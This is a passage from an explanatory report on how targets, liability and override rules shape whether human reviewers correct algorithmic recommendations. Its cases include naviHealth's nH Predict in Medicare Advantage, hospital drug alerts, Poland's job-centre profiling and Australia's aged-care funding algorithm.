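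Lynch also described a 78-year-old man who could not climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down stairs on his bottom. The nursing home's rehabilitation director considered this unsafe. The case distressed Lynch, but she acknowledged that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so it was not clearly a wrongful denial.

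The former case managers said that most of their requests for longer stays failed. In 2021, when staff complained that a physician kept rejecting their advice, a supervisor said the physician might not be reading everything and told them to keep documenting their cases. The supervisor added that some poor decisions were inevitable given the number and complexity of the cases. If a request will probably fail and may also bring criticism, a case manager has little reason to prepare it carefully, so a physician who doesn't read the notes can discourage case managers from writing good ones.

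Other allegations rest on evidence of varying strength.

| Reported practice | Evidence | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining | Former employees | Reviews of performance consider many factors |
| A supervisor told Lynch that too many of her patients appealed | Lynch's account | naviHealth asks about appeals to find unresolved problems, not to intimidate patients |
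| After a patient won an appeal, a supervisor wanted new records immediately so that the review could restart | One former case manager | A barrier to discharge may have gone, or the company may disagree with the ruling |
| Case managers had prepared answers for nursing homes that opposed a discharge | Training document | The answers should prompt nursing homes to supply evidence for a longer stay |

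Appeals typically add several days to a stay. At one meeting, a supervisor presented figures showing that they had added tens of thousands of days in the first several months of 2023. If those days count towards the target, a single four-day appeal would use up most of the 4.6-day allowance on the list of 27. A case manager who had referred the patient for denial exactly on time could still miss the target because the patient appealed.

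Some of the prepared answers are ordinary arguments about coverage. For example, if a nursing home opposed discharging a patient with a feeding tube, the case manager was to point out that the tube had to provide 26 percent of daily calories to count as skilled care under Medicare's rules. Another answer is harder to defend. If a nurse said that a patient was unsafe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar patients nationwide and allowed for severity. The document then includes the question, "Why would this patient be any different?"

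That question puts the burden on the nursing home to explain why the patient differs from an average. Medicare covers the stay if the individual patient needs daily skilled care, and a longer stay than similar patients have is at most a reason to review the case more closely. The script also fits poorly with naviHealth's description of the tool as a guide for planning care, because it instructs staff to use the projection to argue for discharge.

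### Who can approve and who can deny

UnitedHealth's main answer is that the people subject to the target do not deny care. The company lists about 2,000 clinicians who review cases first, and generally calls them care coordinators. They are allowed to approve care but not to deny it. About 1,500 of them are case managers who follow patients already in nursing homes, and 460 handle requests for admission.

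About 122 medical directors make the denials. They train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay does not depend on the number or percentage of requests they approve or deny.

The memorandum states that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". It cites a narrower sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, who said that the company does not use the tool to deny care and that only physicians make denials. The declaration doesn't describe what physicians see or how much weight they give it. The physician who reviewed Frances Walter's case in 2019 cited the algorithm's estimate, so at least one physician knew the estimate and thought it worth mentioning.

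Even if physicians never look at the tool, pressure on case managers could cause wrongful denials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients reach their predicted discharge date and 40 of them still need care. Case managers extend some of those 40 stays and refer the rest to physicians, who wrongly end payment in a quarter of those cases.

| Patients who still need care | No target | With a target |
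|---|---|---|
| Case manager extends the stay | 36 | 16 |
| Case manager refers the patient to a physician | 4 | 24 |
| Physician wrongly ends payment | 1 | 6 |

Wrongful denials rise from one to six, although the physicians are as careful as before. A physician has reviewed and signed every denial, so both columns satisfy the legal requirement of expert review. The law requires a physician only for denials, and the target affects the earlier choice to extend a stay. EviCore's threshold could raise denials similarly, by changing which files reached a reviewer.

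The target could also make referrals misleading. Suppose case managers refer all 60 patients who no longer need care. Without a target, 60 of their 64 referrals (94 percent) are for patients who are ready to leave. With the target, 60 of 84 (71 percent) are. A physician who has learned that case managers are usually right, and does not know that they are close to a limit, will trust their referrals too much.

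The example assumes case managers can extend stays themselves. UnitedHealth says in its filing that they can, but the former employees described asking for extensions and being refused. The procedure may have changed, or their own managers may have discouraged them from using a power they formally had. If case managers could only request extensions, how careful the physicians were and what incentives they faced would matter more than the example suggests.

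UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance records were irrelevant to a lawsuit over nH Predict because case managers do not deny care. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. The judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce records on case managers' performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The judge did not decide whether the tool made coverage decisions.

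Such records could be much better evidence than the recollections of a few former employees, but they may still not show all of the pressure. A UnitedHealth manager declared that personnel files generally leave out informal reprimands and the reasoning behind a dismissal.

### Rules that sent patients straight to a physician

naviHealth also limited which patients its first reviewers could approve. Documents that Ross and Herman obtained told clinicians handling requests for nursing home admission to send certain groups directly to a physician. These included:

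- most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home;
- people whose dementia or other cognitive impairment affected their participation in daily therapy or their benefit from it;
- people with wounds, even wounds that exposed bone;
- people transferring from a long-term care hospital.

The first reviewers at naviHealth could approve a request or pass it to a physician, but they could not deny it. naviHealth required them to pass on difficult cases and described this as an extra safeguard. The requirement removed the chance of a quick approval without protecting patients from a wrongful denial, because the first reviewers had no power to deny care. A nursing home resident who broke a hip had to persuade a physician, while a similar patient who lived in an apartment might get approval from the first reviewer.

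A current and a former employee said physicians almost always denied these requests. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates. Without those rates, outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the company would have trouble knowing whether the extra review improved decisions.

On November 8, 2023, managers told staff that they no longer had to follow "very strict parameters" and could use more discretion. Under the new procedure, first reviewers could approve nursing home residents who met Medicare's criteria according to another software tool, InterQual. naviHealth said an internal review had found that first reviewers could handle more cases. The change came shortly before federal auditors were due to examine insurers' denials, but naviHealth denied a connection.

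The current employee said managers then asked staff to record approvals for these residents in a spreadsheet. The employee refused, and a naviHealth spokesperson was unaware of the instruction. If managers did ask for this, approving a patient brought extra work and scrutiny that referring the patient did not, so staff could have a reason not to use their discretion even if the rules gave them more of it.

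Two employees also said that naviHealth had used nH Predict to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. At the time, the company would say only that the tool did not make coverage decisions. Druga's 2026 declaration confirms part of the employees' account, stating that from 2019 until May 2023, first reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing home admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group maintains that physicians never relied on the tool to deny these requests, but the filing does not explain why staff ran the reports at the point of referral.

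### Denial rates at three insurers

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the fullest figures on admissions. The subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied.

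| Insurer | Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare | Long-term care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana | Skilled nursing facility | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana | Rehabilitation facility | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
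| Humana | Long-term care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS | Skilled nursing facility | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS | Rehabilitation facility | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS | Long-term care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold in three years. Requests also increased, so denials rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000. The company's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent over the same period, so the increase was not visible in its published totals.

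The Senate subcommittee connected this rise with naviHealth. According to an internal agenda from March 2021, UnitedHealthcare was moving these services to naviHealth, and the subcommittee treated 2022 as the first full year of the arrangement. But Druga declared that naviHealth had begun providing some services for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. The 2019 figure therefore includes several months of naviHealth's work, so the table has no full year from before naviHealth was involved. The rate had also nearly tripled by 2020, before the move announced in the agenda.

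The comparison with Humana also suggests that the software alone is not to blame. Humana had used naviHealth since August 2017, yet it denied a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. In 2021, CVS introduced a different AI programme to reduce nursing home spending, but it had the highest denial rate for these facilities in every year, including the two years before the programme.

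UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose by 28 percentage points for rehabilitation facilities and 30 points for long-term care hospitals, compared with 11 points for skilled nursing facilities. According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth does not use the nH Predict tool for the first two. If that is correct, something other than the tool must have caused most of the increase in those two rates, and it probably affected skilled nursing facilities too. One possible cause is that managers changed how they told staff to review requests.

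UnitedHealthcare was also testing an automated authorization model that, according to minutes from April 2021, had shortened reviews and increased denials. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence against approval that reviewers had previously missed. If that is true, some of the new denials were correct. The Senate subcommittee did not report an independent check of the patients' records that could show whether the extra denials were justified.

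UnitedHealthcare also objected to a January 2022 presentation stating that a case manager runs nH Predict while the patient is in hospital "to determine optimal" placement. The company told the subcommittee that if this meant the algorithm decided admissions, the document was wrong. The wording is still consistent with the former employees' claim that naviHealth used the tool before admission, but it does not show how often the tool changed a decision.

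Humana's records suggest that an insurer can influence reviewers without an algorithm's prediction. In November and December 2021, more than 120 reviewers attended each of two training sessions on long-term care hospitals. The material stressed the high cost of this care, and the correct answer in both sample cases was to deny admission. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals then rose from 49.5 to 61.4 percent. Some of the rise may have been a return to normal, since Humana had denied 57.3 percent of requests in 2019 and then suspended its approval requirements in some areas during the pandemic.

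At CVS, reviewers who made final denials could see notes showing what the company's software had recommended. CVS said it did not direct them to read the notes or base decisions on them. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" such recommendations, and urged Medicare's regulators to require rules against undue influence. The subcommittee cited Ross and Herman's reporting for UnitedHealthcare's performance goals, so its report does not independently confirm how managers used those targets.

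Another problem with the denial rates is that they show how often insurers refused to let patients enter a facility, while the 3 and 1 percent targets concerned how long patients stayed. A better test would compare each patient's predicted, authorised and actual discharge dates before and after naviHealth tightened the target in 2023. If the target changed decisions, more denials of further care should have fallen on or near the predicted date after the change. Case managers should also have granted fewer extensions to equally sick patients once their caseload had used up the allowance.

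## Required reasons, sign-off and fear of blame

naviHealth's targets covered a case manager's whole list of patients, so a short stay could make up for a long one. Many hospitals and public offices attach a cost to each override instead. A reviewer who disagrees with the software may have to type an explanation or find a doctor who will approve the decision, and may take the blame if it turns out badly. Most of these costs are smaller than the risk of losing a job. They are also easier to study, because researchers can vary some of them at random and count what people do.

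### Alerts that are easy or hard to dismiss

Hospital software can check a doctor's drug order and warn about problems such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The alert is a recommendation to change or cancel the order. A doctor who goes ahead with the order overrides the alert, often with a click or two.

Doctors override drug alerts very often. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. Frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, so clinicians also override the few alerts that matter.

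But clinicians can have a high override rate without being careless. At one large academic hospital, they received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four useful alerts. A clinician who overrode only the other 44 would have made no mistakes but would have an override rate of 92 percent, close to the 100 percent of a clinician who overrode everything and missed the four useful ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 percent fewer alerts.

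Doctors override an alert less often when it is harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
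| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The levels also differed in content. Most alerts about dose and frequency were warnings, while alerts about unsuitable reasons for prescribing were reminders because the hospital had downgraded them. Doctors might have paid more attention to some alerts than others even if all had been equally easy to dismiss.

Two randomised trials by Strom and colleagues avoid this problem because each compared different ways of handling the same drug combination. *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response* (2010) tested alerts for orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause bleeding. Some of the 1,963 clinicians saw a commercial alert that needed no response, and the others saw one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28 percent of the commercial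 alerts and 25 percent of the alerts requiring a response, so the requirement made no detectable difference.

The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), tested a much stronger obstacle with 1,981 clinicians. An alert made it very hard to order warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which also raises the risk of bleeding. Clinicians in the alert group did not reorder the drug after 57.2 percent of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 percent (20 of 148) in the control group, which followed the hospitals' usual practice.

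Strom and colleagues stopped this trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Taking the two drugs together is risky, but some patients need both, and the alert obstructed their orders as much as anyone else's. The four delays do not show that the alert did more harm than good, because the trial's main outcome was what clinicians ordered, and the changed orders may have prevented some bleeding.

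Much of the other evidence on alerts is weaker than these trials. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

### Having to write down a reason

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics cannot help. Reminding them of the guidelines will achieve little if they already know the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol of a trial led by Daniella Meeker, therefore set out to test social pressure instead. The researchers randomly assigned medical practices to receive up to three measures:

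- the software suggested other treatments when a doctor ordered an antibiotic;
- doctors received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers;
- a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record.

If the doctor left the justification blank, the record displayed a line saying so, which colleagues could see if they later opened the record.

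Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians at 47 practices in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Over 18 months, needless antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent of visits among clinicians who had to justify it, and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control group. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* puts the effect of the required justification at 7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 9.1).

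The control group also improved, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the effect of such a rule. All the clinicians had taken a short course on antibiotics, and they may have changed their habits because of it or because they knew researchers were watching. In the smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the three measures.

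Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) checked the main trial's practices again a year after the measures ended. Needless prescribing had risen from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among clinicians who no longer had to write a justification, and fallen from 14.2 to 11.8 percent in the control group. The rise is roughly what the threshold model predicts when an institution removes a burden on overriding. It also suggests that the requirement taught clinicians little that lasted.

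More recently, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* similarly found that measures based on accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions for children more consistently than digital tools alone.

Meeker's trial is good evidence that requiring a reason changes decisions, but not that it improves them in general. The researchers chose diagnoses for which antibiotics were inappropriate, so the software's advice was nearly always right. At the end of the trial, needless prescribing was about 60 percent lower with the requirement than without it. If a similar rule cut overrides of wrong recommendations by the same proportion, reviewers who would have corrected 50 of every 100 errors would correct only 20.

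The loss might be smaller than that, because a reason is easier to write when there is a good one. A nurse who wants to extend a stay can type "new pneumonia, on intravenous antibiotics" in seconds. A doctor with no medical ground for a prescription has to invent one or face the embarrassment of leaving the field blank. If colleagues read the explanations, the requirement resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty for mistaken overrides, which does less damage than an equal burden on every override. If nobody reads them, good and bad overrides take the same amount of typing.

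### The Home Office tool

In the antibiotics trial, only doctors who rejected the advice had to explain themselves. That made sense because the researchers already knew the right answer. Public offices that require reasons only from officials who disagree with the algorithm usually don't know the right answer in advance.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should act on and what action they should consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International argues that this pushes them towards accepting.

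The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for how many they accept. It said this in a freedom of information case decided by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). If so, officials have no equivalent of naviHealth's length-of-stay goal. They would still have to type a reason to reject a recommendation, and that could matter even if it takes only a moment. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong figures when correcting them meant entering a number.

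One argument for requiring reasons only when officials disagree with the tool is that managers can learn from rejections where its rules may be wrong, and written reasons help them do so. But if the requirement leads officials to accept doubtful recommendations, managers will hear about fewer faults. The Home Office could measure this effect by asking a random group of officials to explain acceptances as well, then comparing their rejection rate with that of other officials.

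In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, which concerns the electronic monitoring of migrants (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the tools unlawfully. IPIC remains among the systems that the immigration authorities are trying out or using, according to Chiusi (2026) in *Automated Discrimination*, an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group.

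### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. A clerk entered personal details and asked questions from a screen, and each entry earned between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's group, which determined what help they could apply for.

The interview left little room for individual circumstances. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, one question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open, but the clerk had to choose one of 22 fixed answers. The software put 2 percent of unemployed people in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

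Clerks could change the result but did so in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The ministry had described the system as advisory but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. Most clerks who let a result stand lacked the time to consider it in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

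The low override rate limits how much good the clerks can have done, though it does not prove that they deferred too much. If 10 percent of the results were wrong, the clerks fixed at most one error in ten, even if every override was correct. They could have fixed half of the errors only if no more than about 2 percent of the results were wrong, which seems unlikely for a score built from a few personal details and a short multiple-choice interview.

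Fear of supervisors, like McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty, applies mainly to overrides that turn out to be wrong, so it should not stop a clerk who is certain that the result is wrong. But clerks with little time were probably seldom certain. A person who can't investigate a doubtful case and expects blame for a mistaken override will usually leave the result alone.

Poland abandoned the profiling system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the ministry, had to set the rules on what data the job centres collected.

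### Australian assessors who cannot change the result

Australia removed the option to override the algorithm for one large group of decisions, those on funding older people's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a level of funding under a programme called Support at Home. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, and a mistake of one level can change a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000.

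The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) has released its internal papers on the change. Since November 2025, assessors have had to accept the algorithm's level of ongoing home support. They can still depart from the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. When they do, the system prompts them for a reason. The department monitors how often assessors depart from the tool as part of managing its contracts with their employers. Its talking points describe the early monitoring as "supportive and educational".

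Lauren Liao notes on the website Aged Care Guide that earlier guidance had promised assessors a way to override the funding level. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government decided to remove this override before the 2024–25 budget. Assessors gather the information, but because they cannot reject the algorithm's output, it is a decision rather than a recommendation.

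The department had a reasonable argument for this. Aged care money is limited, and people with similar needs should get similar support. If lenient assessors could raise the level whenever they felt sorry for someone, people with stricter assessors would wait longer or get less.

There was less evidence for relying on the algorithm alone. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments to judge whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. The review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected anyone's funding. Few people took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the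 tests were.

On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, but Anderson considered many of them inappropriate, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The finding is much stronger evidence that mistakes had no remedy than of how many there were.

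For now, a person who thinks the level is wrong has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao reports that in the first reviews the department upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 percent of those it ruled on, while people withdrew another 215 requests. People with clearly wrong results are more likely to complain, so the error rate among all assessments is probably far lower. Still, an assessor with the power to override might have corrected some of the 132 decisions on the day of the assessment.

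Assessors who disagree can still influence the result in one way, by recording the person's needs as more severe than they are. There is no evidence that this is common, but the rule gives a conscientious assessor a reason to do it. Unlike an override, an altered answer would leave no visible record of the disagreement, and it would corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

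The rule was still in force in late 2026, but the Ombudsman had recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A Senate committee called for a similar change in November, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

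### What nurses describe

Hospital nurses often need someone else's approval to override an algorithm. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert warned that one of Beebe's patients might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce the same abnormal blood counts. Hospital rules required a blood test after such an alert. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she expected to be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood.

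The two costs add up. Let *c* be the trouble of finding a doctor, which the nurse bears every time, and *d* the discipline that follows only a mistaken override. In the notation of the earlier model, the nurse should override when:

*p* > (*L*₀ + *c* + *d*) / (*L*₀ + *L*₁ + *d*)

If both errors feel equally bad (*L*₀ = *L*₁ = 1), setting *c* to 0.2 and *d* to 0.6 raises the threshold for overriding from 0.5 to about 0.69. A nurse who thinks an alert is twice as likely to be wrong as right would still follow it, because the probability that it is wrong is then about 0.67.

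A hospital could defend a high threshold for overriding the software on sepsis. A needless blood test is unpleasant, costs money and carries a small risk of infection, but missing sepsis can kill the patient. *L*₀ should therefore be far larger than *L*₁, and even a nurse who faced no penalty should want to be very sure before overriding. The same rule would be much harder to defend for software that recommends less care, because the dangerous mistake there is following a wrong recommendation.

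Beebe's experience is one person's account, but surveys by the union National Nurses United suggest that others have had similar experiences. Bannon reported a 2023 survey of 1,042 nurses in which 24 percent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17 percent could override the algorithm themselves, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent could not override it at all.

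In a 2024 survey of about 2,300 nurses, half said their employer used software to estimate how much care each patient needs, a figure that can determine how many nurses work on a ward. More than two-thirds of those nurses said the estimates did not match their own assessments.

The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more willing to answer. The surveys also can't show whether the nurses or the software were right. The surveys are better evidence of what happens after a disagreement, because a nurse knows whether hospital rules require a doctor's permission to override the software. About 250 nurses in the 2023 survey reported advice they considered bad for patients, and only about 43 of them could reject it on their own authority.

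### When agreeing is legally safer

Doctors in the United States must also consider malpractice suits. A patient who sues must generally show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided and that this caused an injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works out what this rule implies for a doctor who receives advice from software.

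If the software recommends the usual treatment and the doctor provides it, the doctor is probably safe from liability, even if the patient needed something else. A doctor who rejects that advice and tries something unusual risks a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. If the software recommends an unusual treatment, the usual one is still legally safer for the doctor. Under this liability rule, doctors protect themselves best by using software to confirm what they would ordinarily do. The legal pressure to agree with the software is strongest when it recommends the usual treatment, and the patients most at risk from that pressure are those for whom the usual treatment is wrong.

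Juries may not apply the rule this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how ordinary people judge such cases. A representative sample of 2,000 American adults each read one of four scenarios in which software recommended standard or nonstandard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

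Participants judged doctors who followed the software's advice to give standard care more favourably than doctors who rejected that advice. Doctors who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Participants seem to have given doctors some credit for following the software as well as for following normal practice. A doctor who relies only on the standard of care may therefore be less safe than Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis implies.

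Bernstein and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,334 American adults as mock jurors for *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
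| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI finding than when the radiologist had agreed with an AI that was also wrong. The difference was 23 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 15 in the cancer case. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little protection by itself, since jurors sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was used.

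Fear of lawsuits should make radiologists accept more false alarms from an AI, but it gives them no good reason to trust the AI when it finds nothing. A radiologist who rejects an AI finding of a bleed risks a damaging lawsuit, while accepting a false finding usually leads only to further tests. The safest response for the radiologist is therefore to accept nearly every positive finding. If the AI finds nothing and the radiologist also misses a bleed, the radiologist can still be sued, and so has a legal reason to keep looking.

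When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell to about half. The effect was smaller in the lung cancer case. Jurors evidently find it easier to believe that a reasonable person might reject a tool's advice when they know the tool is often wrong.

Mock jurors read a short description without hearing witnesses or deliberating, and most real malpractice claims end before a jury hears them, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. Doctors may still respond to the risk, since they have to decide how to treat a patient long before they know whether anyone will sue.

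Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), people with employer health plans governed by federal benefits law generally cannot sue the insurer for damages under state law when it refuses to cover care, though they can sue for the benefit itself. A treating doctor who wrongly follows software may have to compensate the patient for an injury, while an insurer that does so may owe little more than the price of the care it refused. Fear of being sued therefore gives the insurer less reason to correct wrong denials.

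### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation that built it.

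One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light in the control room showed the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. Early accounts stressed operator error. Another case is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automated flight had prepared them badly, and they lost control. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the design of the system made those mistakes likely, while public attention settled on the people closest to the accident.

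The dispute over the Australian algorithm is similar. The department forbids assessors to correct the funding level. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that when results have been wrong, the department has pointed to the answers assessors entered. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said that the department had "missed the point". The department may be right in some cases, since inaccurate answers can produce a wrong result. But an assessor who enters accurate answers and sees an absurd result can do nothing about it and may still have to explain it to the family.

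Elish's argument also helps explain why an organisation might keep a human reviewer who rarely changes anything. The reviewer's signature gives the organisation someone to hold responsible. Because the reviewer then bears some of the consequences of a wrong decision, the organisation has less reason to improve the software or allow more time for each case.

A good argument against removing reviewers' liability is that someone who is never blamed for following bad advice has little reason to check it. In the threshold model, such blame raises *L*₁, just as a strong conscience does. Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists do face such blame, since half or more of the jurors sided with the patient even when the AI had made the same mistake.

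The reply works only for reviewers who can act on the incentive. A radiologist can look at the image again and write a different report. Greater personal liability might have led some of Cigna's doctors to refuse to sign denials in bulk, but it would not have given the others more time to read. Employer liability would be more likely to change how much time doctors get per case, because the employer sets the workload.

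Reviewers have a reason to find out which answer is right if they face equal blame for wrongly overriding advice and wrongly following it. In Poland, clerks feared consequences if someone later questioned an override. If accepting a wrong result carried no similar risk, accepting the algorithm's result was the safest choice, however much formal responsibility the clerks had.

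## What appeals reveal about the first review

A weak first review would do less harm if a later check caught its mistakes. In Australia, the aged care department changed more than half of the funding levels it reviewed, but it reviewed them only when people asked. Medicare Advantage offers appeals on a far larger scale. In June 2026, the federal inspector general published two studies of appeal outcomes for patients who need care after a hospital stay.

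The first study covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage companies and their contractors processed in June 2024. These companies insured 86 percent of the programme's members. A MedPage Today article, *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), gives the counts. The companies denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests (12 percent). Patients or their providers appealed 2,445 of the denials (18 percent), and the companies reversed 2,313 of the appealed denials (95 percent).

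naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, according to HHS OIG. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97 percent.

Insurers and contractors denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of all other requests. naviHealth's denial rate for these residents was nearly 50 percent higher than that of other insurers, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Seven months earlier, naviHealth had told its first reviewers that they could approve residents who met Medicare's criteria. That change may have narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

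The second study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. The table combines its overturn rates with denial and appeal rates from KFF. The last column is calculated from the other three.

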